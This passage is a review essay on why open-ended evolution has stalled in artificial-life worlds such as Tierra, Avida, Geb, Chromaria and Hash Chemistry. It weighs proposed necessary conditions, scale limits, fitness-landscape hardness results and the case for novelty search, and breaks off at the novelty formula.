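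They first tried the toolbox on strings of 20 bits, where each bit's effect on fitness depended on three other bits. By the end, all but one of the standard runs had stopped producing novelty, and complexity had generally reached its maximum of 20. Runs with a higher mutation rate kept producing some novelty, but less over time.

Avida was less clear-cut, because whether it has stalled depends on whether one measures novelty, complexity or fitness, and on which version of the world one runs. Novelty fell slowly. Without rewards for logic functions, complexity rose quickly, then dropped and levelled out, probably because simpler programs copy themselves more efficiently. With the nine logic functions rewarded, complexity was still rising when the runs ended. Dolson and colleagues also cite earlier work in which fitness in Avida increased indefinitely.

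The toolbox cannot settle the argument about Geb because its measures do not distinguish Geb's class from the bounded class. But a very low change score would suggest that old components were producing most of the activity.

### Measures from 2025 and 2026

Newer measures have widened the choice. Jain, Reimers and Nichele (2026), in *Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata*, studied a grid in which every living cell carries its own tiny neural network, copied with mutations from a neighbour. They measured variety both in the cells' visible states and in the weights of their networks. Settings that increased one kind of variety reduced the other, so the same change could count as a gain or a loss depending on the measure. One older measure they tested stayed near its maximum even when a single species dominated the grid.

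*Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) instead measures visible novelty, using an AI model that processes both images and text. Each frame of a simulation scores one minus its highest similarity to any earlier frame. Using such a model to propose new targets for the simulation slightly raised the average score, by 0.009 ± 0.004. Such a score could detect changes that a human viewer misses, but it cannot distinguish a new adaptation from a new pattern.

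*Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence* (Akhtyrchenko, Katsnelson and Ustyuzhanin, 2026) scores a system by how its parts move rather than how it looks. At each moment, the method averages the differences in how the parts are changing. It then smooths this record over short and long stretches of time and scores how much the smoothed versions differ. A world scores zero if its parts all move alike or differ by a constant amount. In three kinds of simulated world, settings tuned for a high score beat random settings. The measure can therefore steer a search toward more intricate dynamics, but a high score over a limited period is not evidence that novelty will continue.

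### What no measure overturns

Whether adaptation stops in these worlds depends on the measure. In most of its runs, Geb kept accumulating useful genes until the run ended, and Avida's programs kept getting fitter. But none of these measures has revealed a world that keeps producing new kinds of behaviour that people can recognise. Taylor and colleagues record that Channon himself said at York that nobody had conclusively observed a long sequence of evolved behaviours. Geb may contain such a sequence that nobody has found because its networks are too hard to read.

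The plateau in complexity is nearly as robust. Standish found it in Tierra, and even in Geb the most complex agents stop gaining complexity unless the researcher enlarges both the world and the agents' networks. The main exception is Avida when it rewards logic tasks, and its designers supplied the nine tasks that made complexity advantageous. An explanation of the stall therefore has to cover why few new kinds appear and why complexity levels off, but it need not explain an end to adaptation, which may continue in some worlds.

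## The view that the artificial worlds lacked conditions evolution needs

Many artificial life researchers think evolution stalled in the artificial worlds because those worlds lacked some conditions it needs. Taylor proposed one list of these conditions, and Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley, then at the University of Central Florida, proposed another.

### Taylor's five requirements

Taylor describes five features as necessary for open-ended evolution and claims that together they are also sufficient:

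- individuals robust enough to survive until they reproduce
- a medium that allows a practically unlimited diversity of individuals and interactions
- individuals that can produce offspring more complex than themselves
- mutational paths from one viable form to others that are about as fit, or fitter
- a continuing drive to explore new forms

Robustness was a problem even before Tierra. The mathematician John von Neumann designed a pattern that could copy itself across a grid of simple cells, but it could not repair itself, and neighbouring patterns could disrupt it. In Core War, a game in which programs fight inside a shared memory, programs could overwrite one another. Tierra and Avida solved this with write protection, which lets a program write only to memory set aside for its offspring. Taylor thinks this made long runs possible but also isolated the programs from each other. A Tierran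 parasite, for example, cannot damage its host or take it apart for materials. Living things survive by maintaining themselves against decay. Taylor suggests building decay into the artificial world so that programs would have to do the same, though he leaves open whether open-ended evolution requires it.

The medium in Avida, Polyworld and Geb is too limited, because organisms can evolve only new ways of processing information. A Polyworld creature can evolve a different brain but not a new sense or a new kind of limb, because the designer fixed the list of senses and actions. *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (2018) distinguishes three kinds of novelty. An exploratory novelty fits the existing description of a system, an expansive one requires a new description built from the same concepts, and a transformational one requires a new concept. A faster copying loop in Tierra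 is exploratory, while the first many-celled body in a world of single cells would be transformational.

Von Neumann had also worked out how a parent can build something more complex than itself. The parent carries a description, which it uses as instructions for building the offspring and also copies without interpreting. A change to the description can then give the offspring a part that the parent lacks. Tierra's programs only partly meet this requirement, because the virtual processor that interprets them cannot evolve. Offspring can also become more complex when two organisms combine, as when bacteria exchange genes, but Taylor notes that artificial life researchers have explored this route much less.

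Without mutational paths to better forms, a population gets stuck on a form that any single mutation would make worse. This happened in Avida when only the hardest function, EQU, earned a reward.

Finally, evolution needs a continuing source of change. Competition for a limited resource produces selection, but in unchanging surroundings organisms can run out of improvements, as nearly happened in Avida once programs had earned all nine rewards. In nature, organisms keep changing each other's surroundings through coevolution, in which species evolve in response to each other, and niche construction, in which organisms alter their environment, as beavers do by building dams. Taylor thinks artificial worlds stall partly because they have few such interactions, and write protection makes them rarer. He adds that some sources of change don't increase complexity.

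### Soros and Stanley's four conditions

Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, proposed a shorter list:

1. Individuals must meet a minimal criterion, a task that is not trivial, before they can reproduce.
2. The evolution of new individuals creates new ways to meet the criterion.
3. Individuals decide for themselves how and where to interact with the world.
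4. The size and complexity of individuals have no limit in principle.

On Earth, an organism meets the minimal criterion by surviving and building a copy of itself. Trees created a new way to do this, which giraffes later used. The first condition implies that the founder of a run must already meet the criterion, since otherwise nothing could reproduce. Many evolutionary programs break this rule by starting from a random population.

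Both lists require room for unlimited complexity. Soros and Stanley's second condition resembles Taylor's continuing drive, because in both the evolving population keeps changing what works. Soros and Stanley treat a good genetic representation as a prerequisite for any evolution, which covers some of what Taylor means by mutational paths. Their third condition has no direct counterpart in his list.

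Taylor disagrees with Soros and Stanley about competition. Taylor says that any drive needs selection pressure, and that competition for limited resources is one source of it. Soros and Stanley leave competition out and let everything that meets their criterion reproduce, because ranking individuals risks eliminating a form that would later have led to something interesting. They also claim less than Taylor, since they leave open whether their conditions are sufficient.

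### Chromaria

To test their list, Soros and Stanley built Chromaria, a flat world of coloured pixels that starts out white with a coloured border. Each creature is a coloured shape controlled by a neural network, with a patch of sensors at its front. It starts in the centre and has one chance to plant itself. Under the minimal criterion, the attempt succeeds if the mix of colours in the creature's body differs by less than 12.5 percent from the mix under its sensors. A creature that fails disappears without offspring.

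Successful planters stay in the world permanently, and later creatures can plant on their bodies. A creature with a new colour pattern therefore gives others a new kind of place to plant. The 100 most recent planters take turns reproducing, and none gets priority for being better. Soros and Stanley found the first planter with novelty search, a form of evolutionary search that rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones.

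Soros and Stanley then removed the second condition by preventing the creatures from sensing each other. New arrivals could plant only on the original border or background, no matter how many others had planted before them. They compared five such runs with five ordinary ones in each of two worlds, stopping after 50,000 reproductions. They measured the diversity of behaviour by recording each creature's position at ten moments and calculating how much the positions varied.

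| World | Creatures cannot sense each other | Ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cyan and blue border | 379.8 | 1,272.9 |
| Magenta and blue border | 625.3 | 1,579.4 |

When the creatures could sense each other, diversity was about three times as high in the first world and two and a half times as high in the second. The population also spread into new places and colours in every ordinary run, but in none of the others.

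The effect was large for such a small experiment but not very surprising, because the researchers had made other creatures' bodies invisible, and those bodies were the only source of new planting sites. The measure also shows how widely behaviour varied during a run, but gives little indication of whether new behaviour was still appearing at the end.

### How strict the criterion should be

In a 2016 follow-up, *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, Soros, Cheney and Stanley varied how closely a creature's colours had to match the ground. They did 50 runs of 350,000 reproductions, and each run took five to seven days. To track how far evolution had spread, they divided the possible body colours into 216 bins and counted how many the population reached.

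| Match required | Runs | Average number of bins reached | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 51 | Little change from the founder |
| 87.5% | 20 | 178.5 | Steady, orderly spread |
| 75% | 10 | 216 | Widest range of behaviour |
| No criterion | 10 | 216 | Planting disappeared |

When every creature could reproduce regardless of what it did, the population eventually lost the ability even to try to plant, and many creatures crashed into walls. Under each of the three criteria, the rate of successful planting roughly doubled during the run. Soros and colleagues conclude that a minimal criterion is necessary and must be neither too strict nor too loose.

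The runs without a criterion show that Chromaria needs some selection, but they don't show that a minimal criterion works better than competition. Once planting no longer affects reproduction, nothing removes the mutations that damage the ability to plant, so any theory of evolution would predict its loss. The strict criterion's result is more informative, because it shows that a population can stagnate even when most creatures pass a demanding test, since the test keeps them all alike.

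### Coevolution as a drive

The best evidence for any item on either list comes from an Avida experiment reported in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014). The researchers gave programs the same resource for performing any of nine logic functions, with no bonus for the harder ones. They added parasites to half of the populations. A parasite could infect any host that shared one of its functions, and then took 80 percent of the host's processor time. EQU, the hardest function, evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without them.

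The hosts evolved harder functions because returning to old ones was dangerous and the functions they had not yet tried were mostly harder. Returning was dangerous because the parasites had evolved to perform four or five functions each, including some that the hosts had abandoned. A simple arms race cannot explain the result, because a parasite that performs a host's function can infect that host however hard the function is. If the parasites had lost the functions that hosts abandoned, hosts could have escaped by switching back and forth between two easy ones.

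Zaman and colleagues then removed the parasites halfway through one set of runs. In a second set, they kept the mix of parasites fixed as it had been at the midpoint of an earlier run. In a third, they replayed the changing mix from an earlier run, so the parasites changed but did not respond to the hosts. In all three sets, the hosts became more complex than hosts that had never met parasites, but less complex than those whose parasites kept evolving with them. The continuing response of each side to the other therefore mattered most, and a varied or changing environment could not fully replace it.

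Coevolution with parasites also made it more than ten times as common for a mutation to switch a host from one function to another in a single step. Taylor's requirements for a continuing drive and for mutational paths may therefore be linked, since the drive can select for genomes that are more likely to change in useful ways.

Even so, complexity levelled off, though higher than without coevolution. When Zaman and colleagues started with hosts that could already perform EQU, average complexity fell and settled at about the same level as in runs that began with the simplest function. The environment also contained nothing harder than EQU for the hosts to evolve.

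### Niche construction and Genesis

The Genesis experiments of July 2026 tested which conditions matter. In the first, Sharma reduced the weight of a fitness score to zero over 2,000 generations, and seven of twelve runs stayed active. *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness* (Sharma, 2026) reports tests that removed other parts of the system, including a regulator that adjusts the survival rules to keep 70 to 90 percent of the population viable, and the archive of older genotypes. With either of these removed, more than 90 percent of runs failed, compared with 42 percent for the full system. So even without a score, the runs usually depended on rules that Sharma had written to keep them varied and alive.

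The second experiment tested niche construction by letting agents use energy to release a lasting chemical into the squares around them. In a sham version, agents used the same energy but no chemical appeared, so any difference between the versions had to come from the altered surroundings. Sharma ran each version ten times for 50,000 generations. The chemical built up as intended in the real version, but the complexity of the agents' actions averaged 0.068 in both versions, and the complexity of their evolved forms did not grow in either.

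The sham control is a good design because it separates the effect of a changed environment from the burden of changing it. But Sharma reports only averages for the two versions, not how much individual runs varied, so it is hard to know how small an effect the experiment could have detected. The description of what agents sense lists two background chemicals and the agents' own energy, but not the chemical they release. If they could not detect that chemical, they were unlikely to evolve a response to it. The result is evidence against this form of niche construction in this world, but it would be a mistake to generalise it to beavers, or even to other artificial worlds.

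Sharma suspected that the genome's fixed set of symbols was the obstacle, and replaced the genome with a small network that mutations can enlarge. This comes close to Soros and Stanley's fourth condition. In a later version, where the environments also evolved, the networks grew from about 52 nodes to 467 in 5,000 generations. When Sharma capped them at 52 nodes, evolution stagnated at generation 1,200 and the agents' actions remained much less varied.

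That would directly support the fourth condition if it held up, but these tests used a single random seed, so the capped run might have stalled by chance. It is also unclear how much of the larger network does anything. Performance stayed stable until Sharma had removed 80 percent of the connections, and collapsed at 90 percent. Sharma takes this as a sign that the network's functions are spread across it, but it might equally mean that most of the connections are idle, like the junk in Tierra's long programs.

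These are short papers by one author, with few runs and many changes between versions. They show that complexity can still plateau without a fitness score, at least in Genesis, where all seven active runs levelled off, but they cannot establish which missing condition causes the plateau. In the shorter paper on the platform, Sharma says no Genesis experiment has yet met its own criterion for open-ended growth, a sustained rise in the complexity of the evolved forms.

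### Whether the conditions are sufficient

Taylor's claim that his five requirements are sufficient would be false if a world met them all and still stalled. This is hard to test because the requirements have no thresholds. If a world stalls, a defender can always reply that its medium was not rich enough or that it had too few mutational paths. *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) describes this as a general problem in the field, where later evidence repeatedly forces researchers to refine their requirements.

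Soros and Stanley's list is easier to test, because they designed Chromaria to meet all four conditions. If the conditions were sufficient, Chromaria should keep producing more complex creatures. The longer runs give some reason to doubt that it would. As the ground became more colourful, the colours became harder to tell apart, and some creatures in the runs with a moderate criterion stopped using them. They moved in a smooth arc and planted themselves when they reached a certain compass heading, which is simpler than looking for a matching colour. But this does not show that the conditions are insufficient, because the networks that control the creatures cannot have more than 30,448 connections, so Chromaria meets the fourth condition only loosely. There are also only 216 colour bins, so the number filled could not have kept rising in the runs that filled them all.

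Making a world richer does not guarantee better results. Taylor and colleagues report that at the York workshop, Steen Rasmussen described simulations of protocells (minimal chemical systems that reproduce) that evolved a faster metabolism and nothing else. Rasmussen thought the protocells needed a richer environment, but warned that adding complexity without a guiding principle would probably produce only "black tar". The lists require a rich medium without specifying what it should contain.

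Nathaniel Virgo argued at York that open-endedness depends on the fitness landscape, meaning how fitness varies across all possible forms. Evolution might be open-ended without conditions such as coevolution or niche construction if the landscape is vast, small steps connect many different solutions, and the fitter solutions are generally more complex.

The Avida results give Virgo some support. EQU evolved when parasites made the simpler functions risky, but it also evolved in the earlier experiment, in which the researchers rewarded those functions directly. Coevolution is therefore not the only way to provide the intermediate steps, though its advantage may be that nobody has to write them. Soros and Stanley argue that no human designer could devise an endless series of tasks, and that evolution itself must supply the new opportunities. If they are right, Virgo's landscape might have to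 come from something like coevolution.

### The problem of a single example

The main objection to both lists is that they rest on one success, life on Earth. It differs from Tierra in many ways, including chemistry, size, age and sexual reproduction, and a researcher could build many plausible lists by choosing different ones. Soros and Stanley accept that Earth must meet every condition on a correct list and that every artificial world so far probably fails at least one, but many wrong lists would also fit this pattern.

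They reply that experiments can test the conditions one at a time. They also made Chromaria unlike Earth, with no predators and no explicit competition, so that its results would not just repeat the facts that inspired their list of conditions. This answers part of the objection. If diversity had stayed the same when the creatures could no longer sense each other, that would have been evidence against the second condition. Zaman and colleagues' experiments could likewise have produced evidence against a role for coevolution, and they included many more runs.

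But removing a condition from an artificial world can show that open-ended evolution needs it only if the world was open-ended to begin with. No artificial world is known to be open-ended in the full sense researchers want, so these experiments can show only that a condition helps a world produce more diversity or complexity before it stalls. The same condition may or may not be what prevents a stall altogether. *Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, 2018) described the Chromaria work as the first systematic test of a framework of necessary conditions in an artificial world, and said the field still lacked "an empirically validated theory" of what is necessary. *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, Bedau and colleagues, 2024) still reported less agreement on the requirements for open-endedness than on its signs.

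A second example of open-ended evolution would help narrow the lists of proposed conditions, and Channon and colleagues suggest that human culture may be one. Tools and ideas build on earlier ones, with no obvious sign of stopping. Culture meets some of the proposed conditions, since one invention often creates opportunities for others. But inventions do not copy themselves, and people often improve them on purpose, so culture does not seem to need self-reproducing individuals or blind mutation. However, it is not a fully independent example, because it depends on brains that biological evolution produced.

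## The view that the runs were too small or the search too hard

Artificial evolution may have stalled only because the worlds were too small and the runs too short. Some runs certainly plateaued because they ran out of room, as in Chromaria, which had only 216 colour bins to fill. A related argument is that the search was too hard. Even in a large world, selection might need more steps to reach the next important improvement than any computer could run.

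### Enlarging Geb

In Geb, complexity levels off in a world of fixed size, and Channon tested whether a larger world would raise the plateau. He measured an agent's complexity by counting the different genes that helped build its neural network, and took the highest count in the population. The length of the world and the maximum number of neurons per agent, both originally 20, limit this count. Length matters because a square world of side L holds at most L² agents. Channon tried lengths from 10 to 80 and neuron limits from 20 to 160, with twenty runs for each combination. Runs took years of computing time and included billions of reproductions.

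Raising either limit alone soon stopped helping, but when he raised both together, complexity kept increasing across the whole range. His fitted curve is equivalent to

complexity = a + b log(LN / (L + N))

where N is the neuron limit, and a and b are constants estimated from the results. With L and N both at 20, the fraction is 10. If N grows forever while L stays at 20, the fraction approaches 20 and goes no higher. If both double, the fraction doubles too, and because of the logarithm each doubling adds the same amount of complexity.

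The runs that raised only one limit also let Channon rule out two trivial explanations for the growth. One is that a larger population has more chances of producing one unusually complex agent, and the other is that a larger network has more room for useless genes. If either explanation were right, raising the corresponding limit alone should have been enough to produce the growth.

So the plateau in Geb depends on the size of the world, but the gains from enlarging it are small. Channon thinks logarithmic growth could still produce more complex behaviour than anyone has seen in artificial life. Matching nature in a feasible time would almost certainly take faster growth, and he leaves open how to get it. It is also unclear what the extra genes do, because Geb's networks are hard to interpret.

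### Hash Chemistry

Hash Chemistry is a family of models designed to allow an unlimited number of possible forms. The models score each pattern with a hash function, which is a fixed rule that turns data of any length into a number that looks random. Scores fall between 0 and 1. The same pattern always gets the same score, and patterns of any size can compete.

Suppose there are 1,000 types of particle. That allows 1,000 single particles, 500,500 different pairs and about 167 million different triples. If the scores behave like random draws, the best single particle will score about 0.999, the best pair about 0.999998 and the best triple higher still. However good the current winner is, some larger group probably beats it, so selection can go on favouring larger groups. Horiguchi and Sayama (2026), in *Hash Chemistry*, call this expansion of possibilities a "cardinality leap". They review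 how the main versions turned out:

| Version | What competes | Growth in size |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Groups of nearby particles | Limited, and very slow to compute |
| Non-spatial | Collections of particles with no location | Continued, but with little diversity |
| Cellular prototype | Patterns on a grid, not defined as individuals | None of note |
| Structural cellular | Connected patterns on a grid | Continued, with more diversity |

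The structural version seemed to meet all the researchers' goals, but longer runs gave less clear results. Horiguchi and Sayama ran it for 20,000 steps, ten times as long as their runs on a smaller grid. On grids up to about 300 cells wide, typical patterns settled at two or three cells and hardly grew, though new patterns kept appearing.

On larger grids, some patterns grew enormously. The table gives averages from ten runs at each width.

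| Grid width | Average pattern (cells) | Largest pattern (cells) | Runs with runaway growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.9 | 6.8 | 0 |
| 300 | 2.6 | 13.9 | 0 |
| 320 | 1,855 | 34,111 | 5 |
| 400 | 2,657 | 74,601 | 7 |

The cause is how the program arranges contests. It picks two occupied cells at random, finds the pattern each belongs to, and copies the higher-scoring pattern over the other, with some errors. A pattern with more cells therefore enters more contests. If 10,000 cells are occupied, a three-cell pattern has a 0.06 percent chance of being in any given contest, while a 3,000-cell pattern has a 51 percent chance. On small grids the edges usually prevented this feedback, because they cut off any part of a copy that fell outside. The size of the world had mattered only because of this effect. When Horiguchi and Sayama joined opposite edges so that nothing was cut off, runaway growth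 occurred in 29 of 30 runs, even on grids 200 cells wide.

It's doubtful that the patterns became more interesting as they grew. Runaway patterns filled about 65 percent of the grid, whatever its size. Average scores tended to fall as patterns grew, so the largest patterns were succeeding by occupying space, not by scoring well. Horiguchi and Sayama describe size as a deliberately simple stand-in for complexity, but greater size doesn't necessarily mean greater complexity. Tierra's long programs grew to several times the ancestor's length while becoming less complex.

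Something similar happened in Lenia, a simulated world in which smooth patterns move and copy themselves. *Towards Large-Scale Simulations of Open-Ended Evolution in Continuous Cellular Automata* (Chan, 2023) describes runs on a grid of 512 by 1,024 cells. With a high mutation rate, diverse and novel patterns appeared before a flickering "goo" of fast-expanding patterns covered everything. Chan then penalised the interior of any pattern that grew too thick. Patterns that expanded in lines evolved, avoided the penalty and took over, except in runs where everything died out. In both models, a large world mainly gave whatever spread best more space to fill.

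Changing how patterns interact may do more than adding space. In other runs, Horiguchi and Sayama sometimes scored the two competitors jointly, so that a pattern could beat one opponent and lose to another. Using joint scoring in about 40 percent of contests produced the most kinds of pattern, but using it in every contest kept the patterns small.

### Infinite worlds

Tierra's memory holds 60,000 five-bit instructions, which allows about 10⁹⁰⁰⁰⁰ different states. Any deterministic world in a finite memory must eventually repeat itself, but Tierra has too many states for this to explain why it stalled.

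In *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2018), Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil asked what open-endedness would require if the number of states were infinite. If complexity only has to exceed its current level eventually, a program that prints every possible string in order can qualify. They therefore proposed a stronger version, in which complexity must also never fall by much. Under their complexity measures, random strings are simple because they have no underlying structure.

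They proved that a system with this stronger property must be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can work out all the times at which the system will be adapted to its environment. If a short program could list those times, it could also generate each adapted state from its position in the list. All the structure in those states would then come from a program that never gets longer, so their complexity would keep falling back to a low level.

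The theorem is more a limit on prediction than a method for achieving open-endedness. It gives a necessary condition for infinite systems and cannot explain why finite worlds stalled after a few billion instructions.

### Landscapes that take too long to climb

On a fitness landscape, a local peak is a genotype that no single mutation can improve. In *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, Kaznatcheev (2013) showed that a population can take impossibly long to reach a local peak, though biologists have often assumed that it soon reaches one nearby.

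A landscape with three genes shows how a climb can become longer than it needs to be:

| Genotype | 000 | 001 | 011 | 010 | 110 | 111 | 101 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

The peak, 100, is one mutation away from 000, but a population that always takes the smallest improvement will visit all eight genotypes before reaching it. With 30 genes, the same kind of landscape can require more than a billion steps. A population that took the largest improvement would reach this peak in one step, so the landscape is hard only for some ways of choosing among improvements.

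Kaznatcheev's hardest landscapes have no such shortcut. He used the NK model, in which each of n genes contributes to fitness in a way that depends on itself and K other genes. When K is zero, as in the problem of counting ones, any climb takes at most n steps. When K is two or more, some landscapes have starting points from which every climb takes at least 2^(cn) steps, where c is a fixed positive number. Kaznatcheev and Volgering have since built landscapes with this property from a simple chain of eight-gene groups, each connected only to its neighbours (*All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, 2026). An algorithm that can read the whole network of interactions finds the highest peak of such a landscape efficiently, so the difficulty comes from having to climb one mutation at a time.

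Kaznatcheev also claims, more broadly, that on some NK landscapes no evolutionary process could reach a peak in feasible time, even with sex, large populations or undiscovered mechanisms. "Feasible" here means polynomial time, in which the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of genes. He developed the argument in the journal *Genetics* in 2019. According to the University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution*, he proposed that this difficulty is an ultimate constraint on evolution and could make it open-ended.

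### What selection can learn

Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, treated evolution as a form of learning and asked which mechanisms can evolve with realistic population sizes and timescales. In the model, as Feldman (2011) describes it in *Distribution-Independent Evolvability of Linear Threshold Functions*, every condition an organism may meet has an ideal behaviour. The organism's performance is the share of conditions in which it behaves ideally, minus the share in which it does not. In each round, mutation produces a limited number of variants, and the performance of each is estimated from a limited number of experiences. Selection picks a better variant if there is one, and otherwise picks one that is about as good. A class of behaviours is evolvable if this process can get as close as desired to any member of the class in polynomial time.

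Suppose the ideal is to act when exactly one of two signals, A and B, is present. An organism that acts whenever A is present is right when neither signal or only A is present, and wrong otherwise. If the four cases are equally common, it does no better than chance, even though it has found half of the relevant signals. The general form of this task, called parity, is to act when an odd number of the relevant signals are present. Every wrong guess about which signals matter scores the same, so selection can't favor guesses that are nearly right. With 40 signals, there are about a trillion possible sets to try. Valiant proved that parity is not evolvable, although a learner who sees the right answer in each case can work it out.

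Avida's EQU is a two-signal parity task with the answers reversed. It never evolved when it was the only function rewarded, though the immediate reason was that Avida gave no partial credit.

Feldman had earlier shown that evolution in Valiant's model can learn essentially whatever a learner could learn by asking how well its guesses correlate with the ideal, without seeing individual answers. This restriction can prevent even simple rules from evolving. "Act only if A, C and D are all present" is evolvable if every combination of signals is equally common, but Feldman proved that rules of this type are not evolvable in general if the combinations can occur with any frequencies.

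That result assumes that organisms either act or do not. If they can respond by degrees, and large errors reduce performance disproportionately more than small ones, the same rules become evolvable whatever the frequencies. So a task that is impossible under one way of measuring performance can be feasible under another.

### What the results assume

Kaznatcheev's exponentially long climbs are a proved property of the landscapes, and no new algorithm can shorten them. Unlike many results about computational difficulty, this one doesn't rest on unproved assumptions. His broader claim does need an assumption, that some problems in the class PLS cannot be solved in polynomial time. In PLS problems, it is easy to check whether a candidate has a better neighbour, but it may be hard to find a candidate that has none. Most researchers think the assumption is true, according to Kaznatcheev and Volgering,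 but nobody has proved it.

Valiant's result on parity and Feldman's on simple rules are also proved without unproven assumptions. *Weak Evolvability Equals Strong Evolvability* (2009) lists one other limit, which applies to certain threshold rules and depends on the assumption that the classes NP and RP differ.

None of these results depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. A method that solved 3-SAT faster than exponential time could still be slower than polynomial time, so it would not by itself undermine either of the two assumptions above.

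### Whether ordinary landscapes are this hard

Kaznatcheev's proofs concern the worst fitness landscapes, which may rarely occur in evolution. Biologists have little data on this. The largest study he cites measured 418 of the 512 possible genotypes for nine genes. The proofs also describe what happens as the number of genes grows, so they don't determine how long any particular run of an artificial world should take.

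Several other results suggest that hardness isn't limited to a few unusual cases. *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2014) found that on many landscapes the time to find a new function grows exponentially with the length of the genetic sequence, even when selection favours movement toward it over a broad region. *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model* (Chen and Tang, 2025) studied random landscapes in which each gene interacts with a fixed share of the others. It found no paths that stay close enough to the highest possible fitness, although paths at a given lower level do exist if the share is small enough. *Simulating Evolution on Fitness Landscapes represented by Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Strimbu, 2019) simulated a landscape that is hard in theory for populations that always take the fittest mutant, and found signs that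 it stays hard under more realistic conditions.

By contrast, Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez (2024), in *When is local search both effective and efficient?*, identified a broad class of single-peaked landscapes where random uphill steps reach the peak quickly. On some of these landscapes, always taking the steepest step is exponentially slow. *Vertex cover number of valued constraints is a structural parameter* (2026) looks for conditions that make both methods efficient, such as every interaction involving at least one gene from a small set.

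A more serious problem for applying this work to Tierra or Geb is that it assumes a fixed landscape. In those worlds, the programs keep moving the peaks by affecting each other. Kaznatcheev accepts that a fixed landscape is realistic only over fairly short periods, because organisms change their surroundings.

### Why a hard search might never end

For a population that needs one particular function, a hard search looks much like a stall. But hardness can also keep evolution going, because a population always has at least one better mutation available if it never reaches a peak, where there are none. Kaznatcheev prefers this interpretation and thinks it fits the continuing gains of Lenski's bacteria. According to the University of Oxford's summary, his theory is also consistent with the slow power-law decline in the strength of selection seen in such experiments. The bacteria are not decisive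 evidence, though, since Kaznatcheev concedes that they might be moving from one easily reached peak to another.

He also suggests that an endless climb in fitness could explain why complexity keeps growing in nature. This doesn't follow from his theorems, because a fitter genotype isn't necessarily more complex. Hardness explains why adaptation continues in worlds such as Avida better than it explains why new kinds of organism stop appearing.

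### What a hundredfold larger run would do

If the size of the world is the main limit, running the same world a hundred times longer should add little complexity. Standish's long Tierra runs fit this prediction, since they reached ten billion instructions without sustained growth. Enlarging the world should help, but not by much in Geb. A hundred times as many agents need a world ten times as long. If the neuron limit also rose tenfold, Channon's curve predicts a gain only slightly larger than he got from raising both limits eightfold. In Hash Chemistry, a grid with a hundred times the area would probably contain a dominant pattern a hundred times larger, but that pattern might have no more structure.

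If the difficulty of the search is the main limit, a longer run should keep producing improvements even in the same world, but with diminishing returns. As a rough guide, extending the power law fitted to Lenski's bacteria from 60,000 generations to six million gives a fitness increase of about 55 percent. The experiment would take about 2,500 years to get there at its usual rate. More computing helps even less when selection cannot approach a function gradually. If each additional gene the function requires doubles the search time, a hundred times more computing allows for only six or seven more genes.

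## The view that selecting for a goal closes off the search

On Kaznatcheev's landscapes, a path to the peak exists but may be impossibly long. A search can also be hard because of the score that guides it. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley argue that when the goal is ambitious, following a rising score often leads somewhere useless. They conclude that a search sometimes does better if it ignores the goal altogether.

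### The argument against objectives

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, start from ordinary evolutionary search, in which a fitness function measures how close each candidate is to a goal. Their argument has five steps:

1. An ambitious result is too far from the starting point to reach at once, so a search must pass through intermediate forms, or stepping stones.
2. The stepping stones often don't resemble the result.
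3. A score for closeness to the result therefore rates them poorly, and selection removes them.
4. If the goal is ambitious, nobody knows the stepping stones in advance, so nobody can write a score that rewards them.
5. Some goals may therefore be out of reach for a search that selects for them directly.

The argument depends most on the second step. Lehman and Stanley illustrate it with a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To escape, you first have to push them together, which looks like a step backwards. They call such problems deceptive. A score can also give no guidance at all. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, repeats Stanley and Lehman's example of trying to breed human-level intelligence from bacteria by selecting those that do best on IQ tests. The test would be useless until something about as clever as a child had already evolved. *Novelty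 Search and the Problem with Objectives* claims more generally that a score becomes less informative as the objective becomes more ambitious.

Clune adds examples from history, such as the microwave oven, which came from radar research rather than attempts to heat food faster. Such stories are easy to collect, but they don't show how often invention works this way. Computer chips, by contrast, improved through decades of steady work on a few known measures.

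Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked, provides more direct evidence. Visitors arrived at recognisable faces and animals without a fixed target. When one of these pictures became the target, the same algorithm could not find it again. Woolley and Stanley, in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, cite Picbreeder when they ask whether setting an objective in advance has hidden drawbacks. The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because visitors would have accepted any good face, whereas the algorithm had to reproduce a particular one.

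Avida also fits the argument, since EQU never evolved when it was the only function rewarded. But it often evolved when simpler functions were also rewarded, so a score can work if its designer knows roughly what the stepping stones are.

The argument applies less obviously to Tierra, which had no fitness function and stalled anyway. Lehman and Stanley cite biologists who think that strong selection can hold back complexity, because it removes any departure from a form that already works well. On this view, competition to reproduce can close off a search much as a written goal does. Polyworld provides some support, since its randomly drifting populations ended up with more complex brains than the selected ones. However, Chromaria's creatures lost the ability to plant themselves when nothing selected for it, so removing selection altogether does not solve the problem.

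### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley's alternative is to reward candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. The designer chooses how to describe a behaviour and how to measure the distance between two behaviours. The novelty of a candidate x is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), summed from i = 1 to k

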